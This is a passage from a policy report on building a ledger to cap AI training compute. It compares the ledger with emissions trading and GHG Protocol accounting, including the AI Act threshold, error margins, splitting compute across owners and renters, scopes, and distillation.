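Some of the gap between the hardware and model estimates comes from work that the chips do but the simple formula leaves out. To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results and calculate them again later. Recalculating all of them raises the number of operations per weight from six to eight, so the hardware estimate would be a third higher than the model estimate. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts at a task, can cause a far bigger gap. AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go, used about 5.4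 × 10^13 FLOP to choose each move in its practice games and only 10^11 to learn from it. A formula that covered only the learning would have missed more than 99% of the compute. Language-model developers now use reinforcement learning too.

Errors also come from putting the wrong numbers into the formula. Many large models use only some of their weights for each token, and only those weights should count. If the trillion-weight model used a tenth of its weights for each token, the correct answer would be 3.0 × 10^25 FLOP, not 3.0 × 10^26. Developers may also train on the same data many times, and each pass counts. The European Commission gives an example of a model that trained on 61 billion tokens 164 times, for a total of about 10 trillion. The formula ignores the extra arithmetic that very long texts need, but the difference is usually small. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a detailed calculation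 was only about 6% higher than the simple one.

The hardware estimate also has faults. If two jobs share a chip, current tools can't measure how much of its utilisation belongs to each. If the jobs also use numbers of different lengths, there is no single peak speed to multiply the utilisation by. Erben and colleagues suggest using the speed for the shortest format, which may overstate the total. On an H100, treating 16-bit work as 8-bit work would double the estimate.

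The study recommends requiring both estimates and relying mainly on the hardware one, which is simple, covers every training technique that runs on the developer's own chips, and reveals less about the model's design. The main text combines the two estimates with a geometric mean, while the annex uses a harmonic mean. The choice makes little difference. For estimates of 3.0 and 4.2, both means are about 3.5.

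Averaging the two estimates is less suitable for a cap, because a developer could lower the result by leaving something out of just one of them. A regulator could instead use the higher estimate unless the developer can explain the gap. That would be closer to how the EU ETS treats missing data and would give developers a reason to keep good records.

### What the EU counts and how much error it accepts

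EU law now requires an answer to only one of these questions, whether a model has passed a threshold. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the model's developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that the model will reach it. The developer's other duties include testing the model, reporting serious incidents and protecting the model from theft. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines since August 2026.

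The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) generally count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, including compute used for later rounds of training and for generating private training data. If a developer generates 100 examples and keeps the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts. The guidelines exclude safety tests, calculations repeated to save memory, experiments that only teach the researchers something, and the original training of an older model whose outputs the new one learns from. Whether a cap should follow the same rules for failed runs and for the older models a new one learns from is still an open question of definition.

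Erben and colleagues, by contrast, would generally exclude the compute used to generate training data that other models could reuse, though they note that the AI Act itself mentions such data. Two careful developers could therefore report different totals for identical work if each followed a different document. But both documents count every operation equally, however many bits are used to store each number.

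The guidelines accept an error of 30% of the reported estimate, twenty times the uncertainty that the EU ETS permits in measuring a large plant's fuel. This is reasonable when the estimate is used to check whether a run exceeds a threshold. A run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP is thirty times the threshold, so a 30% error makes no difference to the developer's duties. Developers also have to make some of these estimates before training has finished.

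A 30% margin of error would be a poor rule for a cap. D uses 8 units (of 10^26 FLOP) against its limit of 7. It could report 6.2 units and appear to comply, because the true figure would still be within 30% of its report. Erben and colleagues would also let developers skip detailed tracking of activities that together use less than 20% of a model's training compute. That could leave just under 1.6 of D's 8 units without detailed records. The EU ETS allows its least strict treatment for only about 2% of a large plant's emissions, and the operator still has to estimate them.

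A ledger could copy the ETS's accuracy tiers instead. Small sites might report chip-hours and assume a fixed utilisation of 60%, at the top of the usual range, so sites with lower utilisation would have a reason to measure it. Large sites would have to measure utilisation directly. The regulator would need an official price for a unit of compute, as the ETS has for a tonne of emissions, to decide whether better instruments were worth the money.

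Nobody yet knows how accurate large data centres could be under such rules, so it would make sense to collect reports before enforcing a tight cap. The EU has done this with plants that burn municipal waste, which must monitor and report their emissions but don't yet have to surrender allowances for them (European Commission, *The Monitoring and Reporting Regulation*, 2025).

### Estimating compute from outside

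Both methods rely on records that the developer or the site operator keeps. An experiment in 2026 tested whether someone with no access to the training code could estimate a run's FLOP independently. The researcher ran 88 small training jobs on a machine with two older Nvidia chips (V100s) and estimated the FLOP from the chips' power draw, their memory activity and the traffic between them. The researcher calibrated the method on two thirds of the jobs and tested it on the rest, repeating this with 200 random splits.

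The median error was 15.1% with all three signals and 12.9% with power alone. A small neural network that used the signals together reduced the error to 10.4%. The result for power is encouraging because electricity meters are cheap and familiar. However, meter readings could put a developer's secrets at risk, since other researchers have used power and heat readings, together with assumptions about a model's design, to extract information about its weights during training.

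The researcher then acted as a dishonest developer and altered the jobs to fool the estimator. The most successful strategy raised the median error to about 25%, and in the worst case the estimate was 41% too low. A 41% underestimate would make D's 8 units look like 4.7.

This was a small test, with one person playing both sides on two old chips that used only 16-bit numbers. A modern data centre would have many more chips and more ways to disguise a job. The method also needs calibration on jobs of known size, so the site would have to cooperate. Power readings could probably expose a developer that reported a third of its real compute, but they are not accurate enough to show whether D used 7 units or 8. They could therefore support the site's own records but not replace them. Who should check those records, and with what powers, is a wider question of verification.

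### Runs that cross sites

A power station stays where it is, and everything it burns belongs to one account. A training run can use several data centres at once, and one data centre can host many runs. Suppose D divides its 8 units like this:

| | D's own site in X | Rented site in Y | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest run | 1.5 | 4.5 | 6 |
| All other runs | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Total | 2 | 6 | 8 |

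If the law limits each run to 5 units, D has broken it, but neither site has recorded more than 4.5 units for any run. Site totals alone would not show the violation either, because the rented site's total of 6 units could also come from six unrelated, legal runs of 1 unit each.

The ledger therefore needs an entry for each run at each site, with a run number that stays the same across sites. Adding up a run's entries gives the size of the run, and adding up a site's entries gives the site's total. Hardware records measure the compute used at each site, while the model formula gives the total for the whole run, wherever the chips are. If two sites' entries for the largest run added up to 4 units but the model formula gave 6, the regulator would have a reason to look for a third site.

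The EU ETS has already dealt with a similar problem in aviation by requiring each airline to monitor its emissions under a plan, which includes procedures for keeping a complete list of flights and for covering both owned and leased aircraft. A developer could keep a comparable list of its runs on both owned and rented chips, while each data centre kept its own records. For the site in Y, C's invoices to D would be useful evidence, just as a gas supplier's are. They would be weaker evidence for the joint venture, because its two owners are not independent of it.

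Coverage rules would need more care than in the ETS. A thousand H100s running for a year at the speed and utilisation used above would perform about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, enough to pass the AI Act's threshold. A site of that size is small by current standards, and a developer could link several. The adding-up rule should therefore combine all the chips that one developer uses for a run, wherever they are, and should include small clusters, although the ETS excludes small boilers.

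The rule for missing data would also have to change. At a power station that usually runs steadily, the average plus a margin is a cautious estimate for a missing hour. A data centre may spend most of its time serving customers and then switch all its chips to training for a day. If that day's logs were lost, an estimate based on the site's usual amount of training would be far too low. It would be safer to assume that every chip was training throughout the missing period, at the highest utilisation the site has ever recorded.

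## Deciding which operations belong to a company

Meters and logs can show that a data centre performed 5 units of training in a year, but not whose limit those units count against. The answer is obvious if one company owns the site, runs it and does all the training there. Often, though, two companies own a site, one of them runs it and a third decides what its chips do. The rule that settles such cases is called the organizational boundary. Companies that report their emissions voluntarily have been free to choose their own boundary for more than twenty years.

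### Three rules for shared operations

The 2004 *Corporate Standard*, co-published by the World Business Council for Sustainable Development (WBCSD), offers three rules for deciding which operations belong to a company. Under one of them, the equity share approach, a company counts each operation in proportion to the share it owns. If it owns 40% of a factory, it counts 40% of the factory's emissions. If a contract gives it a different share of the profits and risks, it uses that share instead.

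Under the control approach, a company counts all the emissions from operations it controls and none from those it doesn't, however many shares it holds. It must define control as either financial or operational. Financial control is the ability to direct an operation's financial and operating policies in order to profit from it. A company with financial control normally treats the operation as a subsidiary in its financial accounts. Operational control is full authority to introduce and carry out operating policies, and it nearly always belongs to whoever runs the site. An operator can have this authority even if it needs its partners' consent for large investments.

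The standard illustrates the rules with an invented chemicals group, Holland Industries. These are the shares of four companies' emissions that Holland would count:

| Company | Holland's interest | Who sets operating policy | Equity share | Financial control | Operational control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QuickFix | 43%, with financial control | Holland | 43% | 100% | 100% |
| Nallo | 56%, without financial control | Nallo itself | 56% | 0% | 0% |
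| Kahuna | 33.3%, with joint financial control | Holland | 33.3% | 33.3% | 100% |
| BGB | Half, through a subsidiary that Holland owns 83% of | The other partner | 41.5% | 50% | 0% |

Under either financial or operational control, Holland counts all of QuickFix's emissions, even though it owns less than half of the company, and none of the emissions from Nallo, its majority-owned affiliate. When partners share financial control, as they do at Kahuna, each partner counts emissions in proportion to its equity share.

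Each rule suits a different use. Equity share holds a company responsible for emissions from whatever it profits from, and gives investors the fullest view of its possible liabilities. It is also the most expensive rule to follow, because the company must get data from sites that other firms run. Financial control matches the company's accounts, so an auditor can compare the emissions report with an existing list of subsidiaries. Operational control gives responsibility to the people who can change how a site runs and who have its data, but an auditor may find no list of assets to check the report against. In 2004, the oil company BP reported by equity share and Shell by operational control.

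### What happens when companies choose different rules

D, the developer in the running example, owns its site in X (2 units) and 40% of the joint venture (2 of its 5 units), so it counts 4 units under equity share. C, the cloud company, owns the site that D rents (6 units) and 60% of the joint venture (3 units), so it counts 9. Under either form of control, C counts the whole joint venture. That leaves D with 2 units and gives C 11. Both methods give the correct total of 13, provided that both companies use the same one:

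| | C uses equity share | C uses control |
|---|---|---|
| D uses equity share | 4 + 9 = 13 | 4 + 11 = 15 |
| D uses control | 2 + 9 = 11 | 2 + 11 = 13 |

If the companies can choose their method, any error in the total will probably be an undercount. D's figure is lowest under control and C's is lowest under equity share, so if both want to report as little as possible, their reports will add up to 11 units. The missing 2 units are D's share of the joint venture, which neither company counts. A government that had capped the two companies at 12 units in total would wrongly think they had complied.

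WBCSD accepts such mismatches in voluntary reporting if each company discloses its rule, but it does not accept them in emissions trading. In March 2026, GHG Protocol staff told members of the group revising the standard that when an operation has several parties, all of them must use the same approach, or emissions will be counted twice or not at all (GHG Protocol, *Corporate Standard Meeting Minutes*, 2026). A cap therefore needs one rule that every company must follow.

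Even a single rule can give the wrong total. If the joint venture set its own operating policies, neither owner would count it under operational control. D would report 2 units and C 6, and the other 5 would go unreported. The EU ETS avoids this gap by requiring each installation's operator to report, even if that operator is the joint venture itself. A compute ledger could do the same.

A different problem with equity share is that it counts some compute twice when one reporting company owns part of another. Suppose C reports 9 units and D reports 4, and C then buys 25% of D. C adds a quarter of D's units to its own and reports 10, while D still reports 4. The total rises from 13 to 14, although no chip has done any more work. This matters for AI because the large cloud companies invest in the developers they supply. Microsoft put its stake in OpenAI at roughly 27% in October 2025, and Amazon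 and Google both own shares in Anthropic. Under a control rule, a minority stake without control adds nothing to the investor's account.

### The revision of the Corporate Standard

The GHG Protocol is now narrowing the choice. Its *Corporate Standard Revisions* (December 2025) sets out draft rules from a working group of 58 people, including company staff, consultants, officials and academics. The draft drops equity share, recommends financial control and keeps operational control as an option. A company that chose operational control would have to explain why. If financial control gives too incomplete a picture, a company should also report emissions from operations over which it has only operational control, but separately from its main total.

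Dropping equity share was easy because only 2% of the companies that publicly reported emissions in 2023 to CDP, a non-profit disclosure platform, had used it. The group preferred financial control because it would make companies easier to compare and bring their emissions reports into line with their financial accounts. A company would report emissions from companies it partly owns but doesn't control as investments under scope 3, in proportion to its ownership. In the running example, D would report 2 units as its own and 2 more as an investment. This is good disclosure, but a cap would have to exclude the investment entry because C already counts the whole joint venture.

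The group also considered making financial control compulsory, but it kept operational control as an option, partly because outside programmes differ. The EU's reporting standard required financial control at the time, while the international standard IFRS S2 let companies choose. The board that approves GHG Protocol standards supported the package by 11 votes to none, although five members wanted minor edits.

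In September 2025, one of the working group's subgroups split evenly over whether operational control should supplement financial control or stand alone (GHG Protocol, 2025). The draft does both. By July 2026, the supplement covered only scopes 1 and 2, and companies were to add it if it "enables" a fair representation of their emissions. In that month's *Corporate Standard Meeting Minutes* (GHG Protocol, 2026), one member objected that the earlier test, whether financial control fails to give a fair picture, was clearer and easier to audit. The objection has merit, because a company can nearly always argue that extra figures wouldn't make its report fairer. In the final poll, 29 of 49 members fully supported the new wording, nine wanted minor edits and seven opposed it.

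Leased equipment has divided members more deeply. The first option would assign its emissions based on whether the lease appears on the user's balance sheet, the second based on who has the right to use the equipment, and the third based on which control rule the company had chosen. In the July poll, the options received 14, 11 and 16 votes respectively, with eight abstentions. GHG Protocol's *Corporate Standard Meeting Minutes* (2026) show that they received 8, 11 and 8 first choices when members ranked them in August. A task force was to bring a final proposal to the full group in the autumn.

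One member worried that companies would lower their scope 1 and 2 figures by leasing what they used to own. A developer could do the same with compute. Suppose D sold its site in X to C, which then ran it and rented it back to D. D's total would fall from 4 units to 2 under equity share, or from 2 to zero under operational control, even though D could train exactly as before. A cap has to close this loophole, whether or not the ledger gives rented compute its own category.

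The revision has also slipped. The December draft scheduled a public consultation for mid-2026 and a final standard for the end of 2027. GHG Protocol's *Corporate Accounting and Reporting Standard (Corporate Standard), Version 3.0 Standard Development Plan* (2026) moves the consultation to the second quarter of 2027 and publication to the fourth quarter of 2028. The main reason is the partnership with ISO, whose process now has to fit into the timetable. At least two thirds of the permanent members of ISO's committee must vote in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes may be against. Until the new standard is published, the 2004 edition and its three rules remain in force. A regulator designing a compute cap can't wait for such a consensus, but it can impose a rule without one.

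### Who owns and controls OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute

For some AI developers, the choice of rule hardly matters. Google DeepMind, Meta's AI lab and SpaceX's AI business use chips that their parent companies allocate to them. If a parent owns and runs all the compute its lab uses, all three rules assign that compute to the parent.

OpenAI and Anthropic rent their chips. As of 2026, Epoch AI lists Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave as OpenAI's main suppliers. Anthropic relied mainly on Amazon and Google in 2025 and added SpaceX and CoreWeave in 2026. Because these suppliers own nearly all the chips, a rule based on ownership would attribute almost no compute to two of the world's largest AI developers.

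Project Rainier, which Amazon built for Anthropic, shows how large the difference can be. At the end of 2025, its Indiana campus had about 700,000 of Amazon's Trainium2 chips, equal to 470,000 H100e. Epoch AI's estimates by owner count these chips towards Amazon's total, while its estimates by user count them towards Anthropic's, on the assumption that Anthropic is the campus's only or main user. Both are right for their purpose, but a cap based on the estimates by owner would leave out Anthropic's use of the campus.

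Google rents chips to Anthropic, which competes with Google's own lab. If Anthropic's training used up Google's limit under such a cap, Google would have a strong reason to stop renting to it. A safety rule would then let a few cloud companies influence which of their rivals could train models. The accounts would also depend on whether Anthropic bought or rented its chips. In April 2026, Epoch noted that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, planned to sell them directly to outside customers such as Anthropic. Under an ownership rule, those chips would count against Anthropic, while identical chips rented from Google would not.

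Stargate, OpenAI's programme for building data centres with partners, is harder still to classify. When OpenAI announced it in January 2025, the first investors were OpenAI, Oracle, the Japanese investment group SoftBank and the Abu Dhabi fund MGX. SoftBank was to have financial responsibility and OpenAI operational responsibility. Taken literally, this means SoftBank would count the venture under financial control, OpenAI would count it under operational control, and all four investors would count a part of it under equity share.

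Some arrangements involve a third party. Oracle supplies much of OpenAI's computing through Stargate, and it generally leases its data centres and buys the equipment inside them itself. So one company may own the building while Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI decides what runs on them. A member of the GHG Protocol's working group asked in July 2026 how to treat an asset with an owner, a leaseholder and a separate end user. The staff replied that the task force would look at such cases once it had settled the general approach to leases.

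### Models that a cloud partner hosts

When Epoch AI estimated how much compute each developer uses, it also had to decide whether to include the compute that cloud companies use to run the developer's models. Microsoft, Amazon and Google sell access to OpenAI's or Anthropic's models through their own cloud services and run the models on their own chips. This choice changes Epoch AI's estimates by around 10–25%.

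Epoch decides which compute to count by looking at who pays for it and who books the revenue. Anthropic pays for the compute behind these services and books all the revenue, so Epoch includes that compute, which is probably about 10% of Anthropic's total. OpenAI didn't pay for the compute that Microsoft used to host its models, and before 2026 it booked only 20% of the revenue, so Epoch leaves that compute out. The excluded compute could equal as much as a quarter of OpenAI's own fleet. Adding that much to OpenAI's 1.74 million H100e at the end of 2025 would give nearly 2.2 million.

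This is reasonable for an estimate, but payment would be a weak basis for a legal limit because companies can rewrite their contracts. In April 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that OpenAI would no longer receive any share of this revenue. That agreement could have changed OpenAI's account under a revenue-based rule, even if every chip had kept doing the same work.

The compute that a cloud partner uses to host a developer's models mostly serves customers, so a cap on training wouldn't count it, whichever company it belonged to. But counting it as the developer's could affect whether the developer meets a minimum share, such as the AI Futures Project's proposal that companies use at least 70% of their compute to serve outside customers. Suppose a developer falls short because it uses only 64 of its 100 units for customers. If it is allowed to count another 25 units that a cloud partner uses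 to host its models, its share rises to 89 out of 125, or 71%, and it complies without changing its operations.

### Owning, operating or deciding what to train

For a cap, then, the question is which kind of control should make a company liable. If C decides what the joint venture trains, the running example gives these results:

| What makes a company liable | D's units | C's units | Is D within its limit of 7? |
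|---|---|---|---|
| Owning the chips | 4 | 9 | Yes |
| Operating the site | 2 | 11 | Yes |
| Deciding what the chips train | 8 | 5 | No |

Only the last rule catches D, which trains with 8 units. That rule also best fits the purpose of a cap, because the company that chooses the training runs is the one that can make them smaller.

Emissions trading makes the operator of a power station liable, and that operator also decides how much fuel to burn. At the site that D rents, C keeps the machines running but D decides what they do, so the same reasoning supports charging D, even though C is the operator.

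A regulator could adapt the definition of operational control in the December 2025 draft. Under that definition, a party would have operational control if it had the "power or practical ability" to direct an operation's policies or daily activities, particularly those that affect its emissions, regardless of who legally owns the operation. If several parties were involved, the one with the most power would count the emissions. If the definition covered training compute instead of emissions, D would be responsible for the rented site.

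This definition is weak because people can argue about who has the most power. One member of the working group described an operation where one party sets the policies and another manages the daily work. A compute ledger could use narrower criteria: who can start, stop or change a training run, and who receives the finished weights. For most runs, the same company will meet both criteria, and the site's access records and the rental contract can confirm this. If different companies meet them, the regulator could hold the one that receives the weights liable, since it ends up with the model.

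As the site's operator, C would still have duties. It has the logs and can switch the chips off, so it should report how much compute each customer uses for training and refuse to start a run that would take a customer over its limit. The developer would be responsible for its total, with C's reports as evidence.

Financial control is still useful for grouping related companies. Suppose D sets up a subsidiary, E, to rent the site in Y and choose the runs there. E would have 6 units and D only 2, so each would be under the limit of 7. Adding D's units to those of every company it financially controls brings the total back to 8. A regulator could start from D's consolidated accounts, which auditors already check.

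However, accounting rules exempt some investment firms from consolidating the companies they own, and the GHG Protocol's draft would follow those rules. The firms would then report those companies' emissions as investments under scope 3. Most of the working group accepted this in July 2026, by 36 votes to one with ten abstentions. It may do little harm for disclosure, but under a cap, a fund that owned three developers could have three separate limits. The regulator should therefore treat developers with the same controlling owner as one group, even if the owner's financial accounts don't consolidate them.

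The limit per run must also apply to a joint training run as a whole, before anyone divides it. Suppose D and C trained a single model at the joint venture with all 5 units. An equity split would record 2 for D and 3 for C. If the limit were 4 units per run, neither company's account would show a violation, although both might end up with a model trained on 5. For the annual limits, D and C could agree on any split, as long as they registered it before the run began and the two parts added up to 5.

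## Separating owned, rented and upstream compute

If the company that chooses the training runs is liable for them, developer D is liable for 8 units. A regulator still needs to know where those units came from, because D runs some of the chips itself, rents the rest, and may also have saved compute by learning from another company's model. Company carbon accounts separate emissions similarly, into three scopes.

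### How the scopes divide emissions

Scopes 1 and 2 cover a company's direct emissions and those from producing the energy it buys. Scope 3 covers all other emissions in its value chain, which GHG Protocol's *Scope 3 Frequently Asked Questions* divides into fifteen categories. Eight are upstream and mostly concern what the company buys: goods and services, equipment and buildings, the supply of fuel and power, transport, waste disposal, business travel, commuting and leased assets. The seven downstream categories cover the transport, processing, use and disposal of what it sells, the assets it leases to others, its franchises and its investments.

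Each tonne may appear only once in a company's account, but the same tonne is deliberately counted in several companies' accounts. If generating the electricity for a household appliance emits one tonne, that tonne falls in the power station's scope 1, the user's scope 2, and the scope 3 of both the manufacturer and the shop, so the four accounts record four tonnes in total. This overlap is useful because each party can help reduce the emissions in a different way. The manufacturer can design a more efficient appliance, the shop can stock it, and the user can switch the appliance off.

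The GHG Protocol warns against adding up companies' scope 3 figures to find a region's emissions. It also tells companies to settle by contract who owns any reduction that earns money or credits.

A compute ledger that copied these definitions word for word would let D leave out the 6 units it rents. Scope 2 covers only bought energy, so a developer that rents cloud computing reports the resulting emissions under scope 3, as a bought service or a leased asset. The *Corporate Standard* requires companies to report scopes 1 and 2 but, as GHG Protocol explains, makes scope 3 optional.

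### The compute version

Rented compute does, however, play much the same role for a developer as bought electricity does for a factory. Another company produces it with its own equipment, and the customer decides how much to use and what to use it for. A compute ledger can therefore borrow the idea of scope 2 without its legal definition:

| Scope | In a carbon account | In a compute ledger |
|---|---|---|
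| 1 | Emissions from the company's own sources | Computation on chips that the company operates |
| 2 | Emissions from generating the energy it buys | Computation that it rents and directs |
| 3 | All other emissions in its value chain | Computation embodied in what it buys or owns a share of |

The compute version of scope 3 leaves out most of the fifteen categories. For example, it doesn't need a counterpart to the use of sold products, because if a customer downloads a model and trains it further, that computation is already in the customer's own scope 1 or 2.

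If both companies in the running example draw their boundaries by control, D's own site goes in its scope 1, the site it rents in its scope 2 and its 40% share of the joint venture in its scope 3. The cloud company C operates both sites in Y, so it reports all of their compute under scope 1:

| | Scope 1 | Scope 2 | Scope 3 | All scopes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 2 | 6 | 2 | 10 |
| C | 11 | 0 | 0 | 11 |
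| Both | 13 | 6 | 2 | 21 |

Only the scope 1 column adds up to the 13 units that the chips performed, because every chip has exactly one operator. Scope 2 misses every chip that its operator uses itself, and scope 3 can count the same computation once for each buyer or part-owner. If a government capped the two companies at 15 units together, they would comply, but a regulator who added up all three scopes would get 21 units and wrongly accuse them of a serious breach.

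Scope 1 gives the right total for the industry but the wrong figure for each company, because it counts training that D chose to do as C's compute. The regulator can correct this by adding an entry for compute rented out. C subtracts the 6 units it rents to D, leaving 5, and D adds them to its own 2, making 8. The total is still 13, because D adds every unit that C subtracts. The regulator can also check C's accounts against D's scope 2 figure. If C subtracts 6 units but D reports renting only 4, one of them is wrong.

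The ledger would also need a rule for resellers. Suppose C rented the site in Y from a third company and passed the capacity on to D. If both C and D reported it under scope 2, the same 6 units would be counted twice in that scope. Carbon accounts avoid this by having an electricity retailer report the power it resells under scope 3, so that only the end user reports it under scope 2. A compute ledger could likewise count rented compute under scope 2 only for the company that directs the work.

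### What a cap on scope 1 alone would miss

A cap that counted only scope 1 would miss 6 of D's 8 units. It could miss almost all of OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute, since their cloud partners own virtually all of their capacity, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI's capacity grew from 0.2 gigawatts of electrical power at the end of 2023 to about 1.9 gigawatts, or 1.74 million H100e, at the end of 2025. Anthropic had more than a million H100e by then. If the cloud partners also operate the chips, as C does in Y, both developers could report scope 1 figures close to zero while directing more than 2.7 million H100e between them.

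Rented compute leaves billing records. Epoch estimated OpenAI's capacity from both its power use and its reported cloud spending. For the end of 2025, the spending estimate was 1.64 million H100e, 6% below the power estimate. For the end of 2024, it was 506,000, about a third above the power estimate of 384,000. Converting a year's spending into capacity on a given day requires several assumptions, so bills can reveal a large omission under scope 2 but can't replace the operator's logs.

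Cloud companies rent some of the data centres they use. S&P Global's *Microsoft opens new windows into renewable investment, doubling down on decarbonization* (2026) reports that the data centres Microsoft owns accounted for about 43% of its electricity use in 2025, and that it is leasing more capacity from other firms. The compute version of scope 1 has to depend on who operates the chips, because assigning compute to the building's owner would put a large part of Microsoft's computing in the accounts of property companies.

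### Teacher models and bought data

A developer can also benefit from computation that it neither performs nor rents. In distillation, it trains a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher". The student learns from the teacher's scores for each possible next word, which contain more information than the text alone.

In an article with writers from Google DeepMind, Epoch AI distinguishes three amounts of compute in distillation: training the teacher, running it to produce the scores, and training the student. Rules on training compute typically count only the student's training, which can leave out nearly all of the compute involved. An early student model, DistilBERT, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities but took only 3% of the compute used to train the teacher. If the same ratio held for a teacher trained with 10^26 FLOP, the student would need 3 × 10^24 FLOP, well below the AI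 Act's threshold of 10^25. The ratio may be quite different for today's models, but distillation is now common. Meta, for example, distilled its smaller Llama 4 models from a larger one called Behemoth.

If D trains both models, the teacher's compute is already in D's scope 1 or 2 and counts toward an annual cap. A per-run cap would still apply to each training run separately, so the teacher should be listed in the student's entry. If C trained the teacher and sells its outputs to D, the teacher's compute belongs in D's scope 3.

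It is less obvious how much D should then report. Suppose C used 4 units to train the teacher and sells its outputs equally to ten developers. A carbon account would give each buyer a tenth of the supplier's emissions, because a tonne of steel that one customer buys is not available to the others. But knowledge isn't used up when it is sold, and each of the ten students could learn from everything the teacher knows. A share of 0.4 units would therefore understate what D gained. If every buyer reported all 4 units, the ten scope 3 figures would add up to 40 units, although C used only 4. The full figure is still better, as long as nobody adds the ten together, because it would help a regulator identify small training runs that might produce unusually capable models.

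Bought training data needs different treatment. Developers increasingly train models on synthetic data, which is text written by other models. Generating this data took about 25% of the pre-training compute budget for Microsoft's phi-4, which Epoch AI calls a relatively extreme case. Kimi K2's developers, who are Chinese, had models generate practice environments with tools, tasks and marking schemes. Developers also train reward models to score a model's answers during reinforcement learning, and these can take a lot of compute too.

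Suppose D needs 1 unit of compute to generate data for a large run. If D does the work on rented chips, the unit is in its scope 2, and the EU's method of counting would include it as training. If D buys the same data from C, the unit moves to D's scope 3. C has only run a finished model for a customer, which looks like inference, so a cap on training wouldn't count the unit for C either. D could therefore get round part of its limit by paying someone else to generate its data. The regulator could close this gap by making the seller count the compute used to generate training data as training compute. The unit would then count once toward the capped total, and D's scope 3 entry would show that D had benefited from it.

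### How good scope 3 figures are

The accuracy of a scope 3 figure depends on what suppliers disclose, and companies fill many gaps with estimates based on their own spending. Microsoft's *Environmental Data Fact Sheet 2026* (2026) describes this in unusual detail. In the year to June 2025, Microsoft used supplier data to calculate 60% of its emissions from purchased goods and services and 78% of those from capital goods such as servers. For the rest, it multiplied its spending in each industry by that industry's average emissions per unit of spending, taken from a British government table dated March 2014 and since adjusted for inflation and exchange rates.

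The part based on industry averages comes to about 4 million tonnes, more than Microsoft's scope 1 and market-based scope 2 emissions combined (2.9 million). Some of the supplier data is also less precise than it sounds. Where suppliers disclose only their total emissions, Microsoft divides that total by their revenue and multiplies the result by what it spent with them. The calculated emissions could therefore rise if a supplier charged Microsoft more for the same goods. For some services, Microsoft has begun to use emissions per hour worked instead, which avoids this problem.

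The choice of method can matter as much as the data. Microsoft reports 1.54 million tonnes of emissions from customers' use of its products under the GHG Protocol's rules, and 0.83 million under its own criteria, which subtract renewable electricity. One company's figures can't show how accurate scope 3 is in general, but Microsoft has more money and more influence over suppliers than most companies that report.

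Spending would be an even poorer guide to compute, because the price of compute changes so fast. According to Epoch AI, renting an H100 on a one-year contract cost about $3 an hour in 2023 and a little over $2 an hour during 2024. Converting a 2024 bill into chip-hours at the 2023 price would undercount them by roughly a quarter.

Sellers of synthetic data could report the compute used to generate it fairly accurately. Running a model takes about two operations per weight for each token, so a model that uses 100 billion weights would need 2 × 10^23 FLOP to write a trillion tokens. That is only 0.2% of the compute for a teacher's training run of 10^26 FLOP. For distilled models, the important scope 3 figure is therefore usually the size of the teacher's training run, which only the teacher's developer knows. If a ledger already had an entry for that run, the student's developer could use that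 figure instead of guessing.

### Two totals for the same electricity

Scope 2 emissions should be easier to count than scope 3 emissions because every company has an electricity meter. Companies have still argued about them for years, because the rules allow contracts to change the reported figure. GHG Protocol's *Scope 2 Public Consultation Feedback Summary* (2026) describes the two figures that the Protocol has required from companies with such contracts since 2015. The location-based method multiplies a company's electricity use by the local grid's average emissions per unit of electricity. The market-based method reflects the electricity the company has chosen to buy.

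Many companies make that choice by buying renewable energy certificates. A wind or solar farm earns one certificate for each megawatt-hour (MWh) it supplies, and its owner can sell the certificates separately from the electricity. A factory that uses 100,000 MWh on a grid that emits 0.4 tonnes per MWh has a location-based figure of 40,000 tonnes. If it buys certificates for 80,000 MWh and applies the grid average to the other 20,000, its market-based figure is 8,000 tonnes, even though it still draws the same power from the same grid.

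Certificates can also leave some emissions out of every company's accounts. Suppose a grid supplies 100 MWh of wind power, which emits nothing, and 100 MWh of coal power, which emits 80 tonnes, so the average is 0.4 tonnes per MWh. One company buys all the wind certificates and reports zero. Another uses the remaining 100 MWh, applies the grid average and reports 40 tonnes, so the other 40 go unreported. The remedy is a "residual mix", an emissions factor that covers only unclaimed electricity. Here it would be 0.8 tonnes per MWh, and the second company would report all 80 tonnes. Microsoft uses residual factors in Europe but grid averages elsewhere.

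The two methods can give very different results. For the year to June 2025, Microsoft reported North American emissions of 6.3 million tonnes under the location-based method and 1,232 tonnes under the market-based one. In February 2025 it stopped buying certificates on short-term contracts from existing projects, and it left them out of that year's accounts. Its worldwide market-based total rose tenfold, from 0.26 to 2.71 million tonnes, while its location-based total rose by a fifth, from 9.96 to 12.03 million, as electricity use grew by 24%. S&P Global attributes the market-based increase largely to the change in accounting and purchasing, and thinks Microsoft's new preference for long-term contracts with new plants could do more for the climate. A company that looked only at its market-based total would have had a reason to keep buying the short-term certificates.

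### Whether certificates cut emissions

*Renewable energy certificates threaten the integrity of corporate science-based targets* (2022), from the University of Edinburgh Business School, summarises a study of 115 companies with approved climate targets. The companies' reported emissions from bought energy fell by 31% between 2015 and 2019. According to Scientific American's *Renewable Energy Credits Allow Companies to Overstate Emissions Reductions*, the fall would have been about 10% without certificates. Over the same period, the share of the companies' energy covered by certificates rose from 8% to 27%.

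This would be harmless if buying certificates caused developers to build more wind and solar farms. *Does the purchase of voluntary renewable energy certificates lead to emission reductions?* (2024) reviewed eight modelling studies and found no significant reduction when companies only had to match their annual electricity use with certificates. The money went almost entirely to the cheapest renewable projects, which displaced others that developers would have built anyway. Emissions fell significantly when companies had to match their use hour by hour through long-term contracts with new, local generators.

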